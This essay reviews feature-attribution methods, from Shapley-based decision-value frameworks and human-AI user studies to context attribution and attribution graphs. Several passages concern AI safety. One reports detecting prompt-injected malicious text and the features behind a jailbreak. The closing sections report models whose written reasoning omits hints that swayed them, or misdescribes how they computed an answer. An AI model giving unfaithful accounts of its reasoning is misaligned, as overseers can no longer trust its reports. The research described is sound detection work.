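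Estimating the ideal reasoner's payoff from real data is also difficult. If every X-ray in a dataset is unique, a reasoner who has memorised the dataset appears to know every diagnosis. Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore group similar cases first, and check that the groups predict outcomes about as well in new data. In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it scores 0.5. Seeing the features raised the ideal reasoner's score by about 0.12, a quarter of the score without them. On their own, LIME and SHAP attributions raised the score less than a similar past case did, and every kind of explanation raised it much less than the features themselves.

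### Reviews, random highlights and a simulated audit

Guo, Ustun and Hullman used the framework to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some saw the review with highlights on the words LIME identified as important, some saw it with random words highlighted, and some saw similar reviews.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95 percent interval |
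| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

All three helped. People's answers without an explanation contained only about a fifth of the available information, so there was plenty of room to improve. But random highlights helped even though they can't show which words mattered to the model, so most of the heatmap's benefit may have come from something else, such as closer reading or more trust in the model. The part that depends on the attribution being right could be as small as 0.03, and because the intervals overlap, it may not exist at all.

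In the other experiment, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The gains from four kinds of explanation ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. People can already tell whether a review is positive, and the explanations added almost no information beyond what their answers already reflected. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say that their framework would have predicted this failure before the study began. That is plausible, but they made the calculation after the study, and two experiments are a small test of a forecasting method.

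They also applied the framework to an audit of a model's training. They trained one network on a collection of online comments that included toxic ones and another on the same collection without them. The auditor was Qwen3-14B, a language model standing in for human judges. It had to identify the network from a comment and a list of the network's most important internal features. A sparse autoencoder extracts these features, which are patterns in the network's activations rather than inputs. An ideal reasoner needed only three of them to get nearly all the available information. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose by 0.02 with three features and by 0.04 with five, so it left most of the information unused. People might have used the same lists better or worse.

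### Crediting what a person has missed

An explanation meant to improve decisions could draw attention to whatever the person has overlooked. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for such oversights in an experiment where people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with a model's prediction. The players in their Shapley calculation were seven properties of a video, such as blurriness. The payoff of a set of properties was how much an ideal reasoner who already had the participants' answers would gain by learning those properties. A flickering face had the highest value of the seven when added to people's answers and the lowest when added to the model's, so the model was using this clue well and people weren't. Seeing the model's prediction only partly corrected this oversight.

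Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, estimate that the model's predictions contained about 65 percent of the available information in this task, people's own answers 15 percent, and their answers after seeing the predictions only 30 percent. They propose a method called ILIV-SHAP, which credits each feature with a share of the "instance-level information value", the decision value that the prediction adds to what the person already uses, whereas ordinary SHAP credits a feature for moving the prediction.

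The method needs a record of decisions that people made without the model. Its payoff function works as follows:

1. For a coalition $S$, compute the model's expected output when only those features are known, $g(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$.
2. Tell an ideal reasoner that this is the model's prediction. The reasoner also knows the person's own decision, $D$, and picks the best action, $d^*(g(S),D)$.
3. Score that action on the cases where the model's actual prediction is $f(x)$.
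4. Subtract the score the reasoner would have got from the person's decision alone.

As a formula, with $Y$ for the outcome, this is

$$v(S)=E\bigl[u(d^*(g(S),D),Y)-u(d^*(D),Y)\mid f(X)=f(x)\bigr].$$

Suppose the rain app also uses a barometer, which falls on 80 percent of rainy mornings and 20 percent of dry ones, independently of the clouds once we know whether it rains. The commuter goes only by the clouds. On a cloudy morning with a steady barometer, the chance of rain is 24 percent, so the commuter carries an umbrella and shouldn't. On such days, carrying it averages −37.8 and leaving it averages −24.3, so the full forecast is worth 13.5 points. If the ideal reasoner takes every stated forecast at face value, the payoffs are:

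| Features known | Forecast | Reasoner's choice | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 30% | no umbrella | 13.5 |
| clouds | 56% | umbrella | 0 |
| barometer | 10% | no umbrella | 13.5 |
| both | 24% | no umbrella | 13.5 |

The ILIV-SHAP values are about −6.8 for the clouds and +6.8 for the barometer, so the method identifies the barometer as the feature this commuter needs to look at. Ordinary SHAP values for the forecast are +0.20 for the clouds and −0.26 for the barometer, which makes the two features look almost equally important, although the commuter already knows about one of them.

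In this example, the two values add up to 0, not 13.5, because the average forecast of 30 percent would have been reason enough to leave the umbrella at home. This contradicts the statement by Guo, Wu and colleagues that the scores sum to the information value of the model's output, which is true only when the average prediction has no value of its own. The payoff also falls from 13.5 to 0 when the clouds are added first, although they expect it not to fall as more features are added.

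They tested the method on 421 Americans, whom they recruited online to estimate the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each participant priced 12 houses alone, then revised the estimates after seeing a model's prediction. The participants saw six features of each house, but two of them had meaningless names, "Feature X" and "Feature Y", and rescaled values. One model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 percent. Participants got no explanation, SHAP values, or SHAP values with highlights on the features that ILIV-SHAP rated highly. The table gives the average fall in people's error, in percentage points:

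| Model | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| four understandable features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

Ordinary SHAP values made almost no difference with either model. The highlights improved the result by about one point with the six-feature model, a significant gain over both SHAP alone and no explanation. They made it worse by about one point with the four-feature model, possibly because they pointed to features people already understood and then counted too heavily.

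Guo, Wu and colleagues also expected the six-feature model to help people more overall, because it had more information to add. Its advantage was only 0.28 points, which was not significant (p = 0.555), and came entirely from the group with highlights. The reported intervals appear to treat each participant's 12 answers as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They hid the meaning of two features to guarantee that the model had something to add, whereas a hospital or bank would first have to find out what its staff overlook.

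When software makes the decision, there is no need to measure how people behave. *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026) considers decisions that an optimiser makes from a model's forecasts, such as when to buy and sell electricity, and uses Shapley values to divide the value of those decisions among the forecasting model's features. It finds cases where a feature's influence on the forecast is a poor guide to its influence on the value of the decision. As with other Shapley methods, the results depend on how an absent feature is defined.

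### Evidence from user studies

An experiment on explanations needs a group that sees the model's prediction without an explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) included one and found that the prediction made people more accurate, while adding an explanation had no significant further effect. Without that group, the researchers would have credited the explanation with the benefit of the prediction. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar pattern for visual reasoning, where most of the gain came from the prediction and the extra forms of support did not differ significantly.

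*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* is the most detailed test of Shapley values. It compared eight versions that differ in how they fill in absent features. Thirty-seven participants, including five professional fraud analysts, judged risks such as fraud and loan default in 3,735 case reviews. They saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four features with the largest attributions and a sentence about each. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference from the baseline, which was the control condition for accuracy and confidence and the average explanation for clarity.

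| Absent features come from | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a baseline of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| a baseline of averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| the marginal distribution | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| separate draws for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| the conditional distribution | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| counterfactual cases | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. The conditional version raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 percent but did not change accuracy. This is worrying in a fraud department, where a confident analyst may stop checking. Standard computational tests of attributions did not predict which versions people would find clear. People were also less confident when the credit was concentrated on a few features, although designers often assume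 that short explanations are easier to use.

The accuracy results are imprecise. For separate draws, the best version, the 95 percent interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, which is consistent with either a useful gain or a moderate loss in accuracy. The attributions came from a neural network that approximated KernelSHAP to save time. Its top feature matched KernelSHAP's in only 63 percent of cases for the conditional version and 53 percent for the counterfactual one. These two versions raised confidence the most, so people may have felt surer because of explanations that often identified the wrong top feature.

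*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised one, because the experiments covered many kinds of explanation besides attributions, and the experiments with explanations also differed in other ways from those without.

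Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI classified 73 percent of bird pictures correctly, people 81 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

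### Why help can hurt, and what feedback might change

Extra information never hurts an ideal reasoner, so these losses must come from how people use it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for squared error and similar measures, the benefit of an AI's advice equals the value of the information it adds minus a penalty for misusing it. If the penalty exceeds that value, the person would do better without the advice.

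One way to misuse an AI's output is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70 percent of ill patients and 1 percent of healthy ones. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5 percent, and two independent flags raise it to 83 percent. But if the AI relies on the same X-ray shadow as the doctor and always agrees with her, its flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5 percent. A doctor who takes the AI's flag as independent confirmation may treat a patient who is probably healthy.

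For a doctor who already has the features and the prediction, an explanation adds no information, so it can affect only the penalty. An attribution that highlights the shadow could help her realise that the AI has no new evidence. It could also make her more certain that the shadow is a tumour, and the confidence results from the fraud study suggest that this is a real risk.

People could learn to tell these situations apart if they found out afterwards who was right, but most experiments don't allow this. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions that told participants the correct answers. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. When participants received explanations but no feedback, the human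 and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than that baseline (g = 0.30). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This fits the theory, because the ideal reasoner does better by knowing how signals relate to outcomes, and a participant who never sees the outcomes can't learn that relationship. The evidence is still limited. The positive figure is based on 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomized feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

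### When nobody knows the utilities

The value of information depends on a utility function, and most users of a model have never written one down. A doctor knows that a missed cancer is worse than a needless biopsy, but not necessarily how many times worse, and the ratio may differ between young and old patients. A critic can therefore object that the framework replaces a vague question about good explanations with a precise one that nobody can answer.

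Guo, Ustun and Hullman, like Guo, Wu and colleagues, respond by testing a whole class of utility functions at once. For a yes-or-no outcome, any decision problem is equivalent to a proper scoring rule, which scores stated probabilities so that people expect their best score when they report what they believe. Every such rule is a mixture of V-shaped ones, each with a single threshold at which the best action changes. If one signal is at least as useful as another at every threshold, it is at least as useful for every utility function. Statisticians then call it more informative in the sense of David Blackwell, who developed this comparison in the 1950s.

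The commuter's threshold depends on how unpleasant it is to get wet. If carrying the umbrella on a dry day still costs 50, the clouds and the barometer compare as follows:

| Cost of getting wet | Carry an umbrella if the chance of rain exceeds | Value of the clouds | Value of the barometer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 33% | 16.5 | 17 |
| 400 | 11% | 12.5 | 4 |

Neither signal is better for everyone. Someone in an expensive suit should prefer the clouds, which rarely fail to appear before rain, while someone in a raincoat should prefer the barometer, which gives fewer false alarms. The test doesn't settle which signal to use, but it shows that the choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A doctor may find it easier to say whether a missed cancer is more than ten times as bad as a needless biopsy than to name an exact figure.

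Guo, Ustun and Hullman also define a signal's robust value as its lowest value at any threshold. This measure is too strict to be useful if every possible threshold counts, because any signal that always leaves some doubt then has a robust value of zero. For example, a commuter who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 5 percent will carry it whatever the clouds look like, so the clouds are worth nothing to that commuter. Limiting the losses to a plausible range solves this. If getting wet loses a commuter between 50 and 400 points, the clouds are always worth at least 3 points and the barometer at least 4.

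Scoring rules can be used when it isn't known how bad each kind of mistake would be, but someone still has to specify what the reader of an explanation is deciding and what would make the choice right. A refused loan applicant, for example, might be deciding whether to appeal. The explanation would be valuable if it helped applicants whose cases were wrongly decided to appeal and helped the others avoid appealing needlessly. A lender could test that with real applicants. But the laws that entitle applicants to an explanation don't require it to improve their decisions, so a lender whose explanations failed the test would still have to provide them.

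## What attributions show about a model's reasoning

A Shapley value can't show how a model reached its answer, which is often what people want to know when they ask for an explanation. The value depends only on the model's outputs, and very different computations can produce the same outputs.

### Two ways to add

Two programs can add a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 in different ways. The first adds the units, carries a 1 if they come to 10 or more, and then adds the tens. The second looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 possible sums. Given 36 and 59, both return 95. Both also get attributions of 36 for the first number and 59 for the second, measured against a baseline of two zeros.

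Examining the output more closely doesn't separate the programs. Suppose we explain only the tens digit of the answer, which is 9, and treat each of the four input digits as a feature:

| Digit | Shapley value |
| --- | --- |
| the 3 in 36 | 3 |
| the 6 in 36 | 1/2 |
| the 5 in 59 | 5 |
| the 9 in 59 | 1/2 |

The 6 and the 9 share one point because they add up to more than 10. The lookup table gets exactly the same values without carrying, so the shared point doesn't show that a program carries. Every payoff comes from running the program on some input, so two programs that always give the same outputs have the same payoffs, and therefore the same Shapley values and interactions. The impossibility theorems are about how little an attribution reveals of a model's other outputs, but even a complete list of outputs wouldn't show whether the program carries.

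The difference matters for new kinds of input. The first program's method also works for 136 + 59, but the table has no entry for it.

Language models can use a mixture of methods. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model adds partly with internal features that work like entries in a lookup table. One feature is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Finding this required looking inside the model.

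### Influence, process and reasons

"The model used the applicant's grades" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The grades influenced the output. | The output changes when someone changes the grades. |
| A particular internal process used them. | Interfering with that process changes the output in the way the claim predicts. |
| The model treated them as a reason. | The grades count for or against the applicant because of what they indicate, and stop counting when they no longer indicate it. |

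An attribution over inputs is relevant only to the first claim. The evidence for the third claim is my own suggestion, because philosophers disagree about what acting for a reason requires and whether a machine can do it.

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, the facts that count for or against an action, from motivating reasons, the considerations someone actually acts on. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who make decisions with the help of an AI system often need its reasons. In the paper's example, Herbert, a manager hiring for a senior position, puts an applicant called April in his top three because of her work experience, excellent grades and knowledge of a foreign language. The system leaves her out of its top three and doesn't explain why.

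Herbert knows that the system may be biased against Black women like April, or that its output may reflect something he missed, for example that people with her combination of qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. He can't tell which, so his choice to follow or overrule the system is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues add that people are morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. If the system is biased and he follows it, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. Knowing the system's reasons would let him compare them with his own.

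A feature attribution would help Herbert in some cases. If most of the credit went to April's postcode and hobbies, he could suspect that they were proxies for race. But if her grades and foreign language had large negative values, he still wouldn't know whether the system had found a real pattern or had a bug. He would need to know what the system inferred from her qualifications. A list of good reasons for the recommendation wouldn't be enough either, unless those reasons had produced it.

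The tests of Hornischer and Leitgeb's reasons vectors support the second claim, since changing high-scoring neurons changed the networks' answers. They don't establish the third, because a neuron can make an answer more probable without the network responding to what makes that answer a good one.

### Turning a prompt into features

For a language model, a feature can be a word, a sentence or a whole document. The output is usually the probability of the response the model originally gave.

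Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use sentences. Their method explains which parts of the text supplied with a question led to a statement in the model's answer:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences from the text, giving each an even chance of staying.
2. Compute the probability that the model would now produce the original statement, and convert it to log-odds.
3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
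4. Fit a linear model with one weight per sentence, using LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero.

The weights are the attributions. With enough samples and no LASSO, they would be Banzhaf values, because random deletion makes every coalition equally likely. The method can work with few samples because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

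Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small language models, using questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that required several documents, and news summaries. With 32 deletions, the method matched or beat deleting each sentence in turn, and also matched or beat methods based on attention weights, gradients or similarity of meaning. When someone had hidden malicious instructions in the text to control the model's answer, the method ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time. Attribution suits this task because the goal is to find which text influenced the answer.

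A source can cause a model to make a statement without supporting that statement, for instance when the model misreads the source. Such a mismatch is a useful warning that the statement may be wrong. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave a model only the most influential sources and asked whether its own answer followed from them, it evaluated the answer's accuracy better than when it had the full text.

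Deleting part of a text, though, changes the meaning of what remains. Removing "never" from "Her acting never fails to impress" turns the compliment into an insult. Deleting a sentence that introduces a person leaves a later "she" referring to nobody. Replacing words with a placeholder shows where they were but produces text unlike anything people write. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes calling an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of a specified set of changes to within a stated error and the model's training included inputs changed in that way. Most models have not been trained on such inputs.

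*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) compares whole responses instead of probabilities. It removes words from a prompt, has the model write a new response, and measures how similar the new response's vocabulary is to the original's. A word's score is the average similarity when the word is in the prompt minus the average when it is not. Despite the method's name, this is closer to a Banzhaf value than to a Shapley value. The method works without access to the model's probabilities, but it can miss a reversal in meaning, because "you should take this drug" and "you should not take this drug" have nearly the same vocabulary.

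The TokenSHAP paper tested its method by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether those words got less credit than the original ones. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model rated the words itself, and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores should show no difference on average, so only about half of TokenSHAP's difference can clearly be attributed to the method.

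### Interactions in long prompts

Words can interact so strongly that giving each one a single number is very misleading. Suppose a model scores the sentence about acting at +1 when both "never" and "fails" are hidden, −2 when only one of them is visible, and +3 when both are. Whichever word is revealed first lowers the score by 3, and revealing the second raises it by 5. Each word has a Shapley value of +1, so both seem mildly positive. Reporting their interaction of +8 would show that the praise comes from the combination.

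Checking every combination is impractical for long texts, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five words from a hundred. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that only a few interactions are usually large. It chooses which words to hide with a scheme borrowed from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. The scheme sorts interactions into bins so that most bins contain at most one large interaction. Changing whether certain words are hidden flips the sign of an interaction's signal if the interaction includes an odd number of those words, so the pattern of flips shows which words the interaction contains.

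SPEX can handle about 1,000 features. On long inputs, it predicted the effects of hiding random words up to 20 percent better than methods that give each word a single number. In one case, the answer to a question was spread over three of 128 sentences, and SPEX's highest-ranked three-way interaction consisted of exactly those sentences.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model chose the wrong answer 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two appearances of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among both appearances of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar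 puzzle instead of the one it was given. That is a good hypothesis about the model's reasoning, but it remains a hypothesis because the interaction only describes outputs. Someone could test it by telling the same story without the familiar words.

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this about tenfold by also using the fact that when a large group of words has a strong interaction, smaller groups within it usually do too. In the paper's tests, this was true of more than 80 percent of the groups obtained by dropping one word. Decision trees are good at learning such nested patterns, so the method fits trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked prompts and extracts the interactions from the trees.

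SPEX can fail if many interactions matter about equally. When it succeeds, it finds which combinations of inputs matter. Butler and colleagues regard this as preparation for the separate task of finding how the model computes with those combinations.

### Credit for uninformative words

Attributions over prompts often assign surprisingly little influence to the words that carry the information. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024), since rewritten with newer models, studies language models used in place of customers in market research. The model chooses between flight A, which costs $200 and takes five hours, and flight B, which costs $350 and takes two. The features are the 49 pieces of the prompt, mostly words and line breaks, and the output is the log-odds of answering "A". An underscore replaces each missing word.

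For one model, Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times together got 11.2 percent of the credit, measured by absolute value. They would have got 8.2 percent if every piece of the prompt had received equal credit. The most influential piece was the "B." at the end of the instruction to answer with a single letter, A or B. Across sixteen versions of the question, the median share for prices and times ranged from 8.6 percent for Muse Glimmer to 37.7 percent for Gemma 4 31B.

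The models do take prices into account. In the ten versions where one flight was better in some way and worse in none, all four models chose the better flight every time. Removing any one price or time from the complete prompt also moved Muse Glimmer's log-odds by at least 1.5, although none of these four features had a Shapley value larger than 0.37. The Shapley value averages over prompts that are mostly underscores, where a lone price means little. The shares also depend on what counts as a feature. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the median share rose from 19.1 to 64.7 percent when all the other words counted as a single feature.

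Mohammadi has more direct evidence that some influences aren't reasons. Inserting four invisible characters after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.44 to 0.53. Writing "costs only $200" had the same effect, which looks like a human response to marketing, but across 1,024 equivalent wordings of the question, "only" raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. Raising the price by $150 changed the log-odds by −3.25 in the original wording and −2.50 after ten changes of wording and layout. The response to price is far more consistent, as we would expect if the model treats price as a reason, though wording still affects it.

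*Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* finds a similar pattern inside models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Blocking access to the model's internal representations of common words and formatting affected performance more than blocking access to those of informative words. This may be because the model gathers information from the informative words and stores it at the positions of the common words and formatting. If so, we can't tell from a position's influence which words the information came from.

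### Text the model already knows

A retrieved document may get a low attribution because it is irrelevant, or because the model learned the same facts in training. The second case is the "1 OR 1" problem from the first section, with the document and the model's training as the two inputs. Averaging over coalitions can't solve it here, because every coalition includes what the model learned in training.

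Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three language models further on a collection of documents and compared four attribution methods, including ContextCite, before and after that training. They used 1,987 questions about cybersecurity, each accompanied by three passages from the collection and three that the models had never seen.

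The two rankings overlapped by 0.34 to 0.56 on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier to compare SHAP with nuSHAP. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.3, so some of the rankings agreed little more than random orderings would. Trinh and colleagues also adapted the scores to predict whether each passage came from the training documents. The best method was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

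Some count it as a failure when training changes how passages rank, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after training. But the change may be correct for a measure of influence, since a passage matters less to a model that has already learned its contents. The scores mislead people who treat them as citations and discard a low-scoring passage needed for checking the answer.

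### Tracing internal steps

To find out how a model computes an answer, researchers have to study its internal parts. One approach is to treat the parts as features, as Butler and colleagues did with the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which move information between positions in a text. Accounting for interactions between heads let them remove more heads without harming performance than scoring each head separately did.

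Attribution graphs go further and map the steps between prompt and answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic. It works roughly like this:

1. Train a second network to imitate some of the model's layers with a large set of internal features, only a few of which are active at a time. These tend to correspond to recognisable ideas, while the model's own neurons often respond to many unrelated ones.
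2. Run the model on a prompt and record which internal features are active.
3. Add a correction wherever the imitation is inaccurate, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected imitation now gives exactly the same output as the model for this prompt.
4. Draw an arrow from each active feature $s$ to each later feature $t$ that it affects, with the strength $A_{s\to t}=a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
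5. Remove the features and arrows that contribute least to the output.

In one example, the prompt gives the name "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through internal features for the word's first letter and ends at features that promote "DAG".

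A graph like this could distinguish the two adding programs, because carrying and looking up an answer involve different steps. But the imitation can have the same weakness as an attribution over inputs. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the corrected imitation may use a different mechanism from the model even though their outputs match. They therefore changed internal features in the original model and checked the effects against their graphs. The effects generally agreed in direction and pattern, with some deviations.

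The review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes interventions on prompts that asked for the opposite of a word in several languages. Replacing the internal features for "opposite" with those for "synonym" changed the answer to a synonym, and replacing the features for the language or the word also changed the answer to match. These results are good evidence that the model has separate features for the operation, the word and the language. However, the synonym swap needed about four times the normal activity in every language, so the test shows more clearly what the features can do than how much they normally contribute.

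Other researchers have made similar checks. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) found that interfering with the features and paths in a graph changed the probability of the output much more than interfering with random ones. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds graphs for an image-generating model, tests individual connections by switching off one feature in the original model and comparing the effect with the graph's prediction. This test is stricter because a graph could include the important features but connect them wrongly.

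The graphs also leave a lot out:

- They take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. In the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns.
- The corrections have no arrows leading into them, so whatever the imitation fails to capture remains unexplained. Without corrections, the best imitation of an 18-layer model predicted the same next word or word fragment as the model on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.
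- Removing minor features typically makes a graph ten times smaller but loses about 20 percent of the behaviour it explained. What remains may still have tens of thousands of arrows.
- Someone has to decide what each internal feature means, usually by reading examples of text that activate it.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the last of these jobs. The system groups internal features by what activates them and what they affect, then has language models write and score a description of each group. It recovered interpretable graphs for tasks that people had already analysed by hand. It also found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) that led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful advice.

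Some researchers use the shape of a graph without interpreting its parts. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports that when models answer questions from retrieved documents, correct answers tend to have deep, well-connected graphs, while answers unfaithful to the documents have fragmented ones. It uses this difference to train a classifier that detects unfaithful answers. Such a classifier could be useful for flagging these answers, but it wouldn't explain what went wrong.

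### Influence within written reasoning

Attributions are still useful for the many language models that write out their reasoning before answering, because that text is itself an output and may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* inserted errors into the written reasoning of older OpenAI models. Among problems that GPT-4 had originally solved, the error did not carry through to the answer 68 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4 may have answered without using its written reasoning, or it may have corrected the error. The first possibility can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 still got 65 percent right after the error on problems that it could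 solve only by writing out its reasoning.

Testing one step at a time also misses the influence of steps that can substitute for each other, such as two statements of the same intermediate result. Shapley values over the steps can account for this, but computing them requires running the model on reasoning with large gaps.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) measures a sentence's influence by having the model write replacements for it, which avoids gaps and keeps the text natural. The method stops the reasoning just before the sentence, has the model continue from there many times, and compares the final answers with those it gets when the original sentence stays in place. The measured effect includes everything the sentence caused the model to write afterwards. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had unusually large effects.

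Researchers can also use attributions to compare a model's answer with the explanation given for it. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) computes how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer and to the explanation. If these contributions differ greatly, the answer and the explanation came from different parts of the prompt. The explanation may still be wrong when the contributions match, because the same words can lead to both a correct answer and a false account of how the model found it.

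The clearest mismatches between a model's written reasoning and the influences on its answer come from experiments with hints. A researcher asks the model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint makes the model switch to that answer, the hint influenced the output. No averaging rule is needed to establish this, because only one feature is added. The researcher then checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

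*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested two kinds of hint. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer. The subtler hint was a set of worked examples placed before the question, with their options reordered so that the right answer was always (A). The suggested answer lowered one model's accuracy by 36 percentage points, while the pattern of (A)s lowered accuracy much less. The models' explanations almost never mentioned either hint. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length, with hints such as a suggestion from the user or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. A model could also answer these questions without writing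 much down, and its text may be more informative when it needs the written steps to reach an answer.

These experiments can prove, without any theory of how the model works, that a written explanation left out something important. But they test only the influences that somebody thought to vary, so an explanation that passes them may still be incomplete.

Some mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its internal computation can be found only by examining the computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) looks for such mismatches by tracing graphs for selected words in the written reasoning. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its research on attribution graphs, describes a maths problem where Claude started from a suggested answer and worked out steps that would lead to it. It also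 reports that Claude, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, described adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, although its graph showed a quite different method. Changing the numbers could not have exposed this mismatch, because both methods give the same answer, which here is 95.
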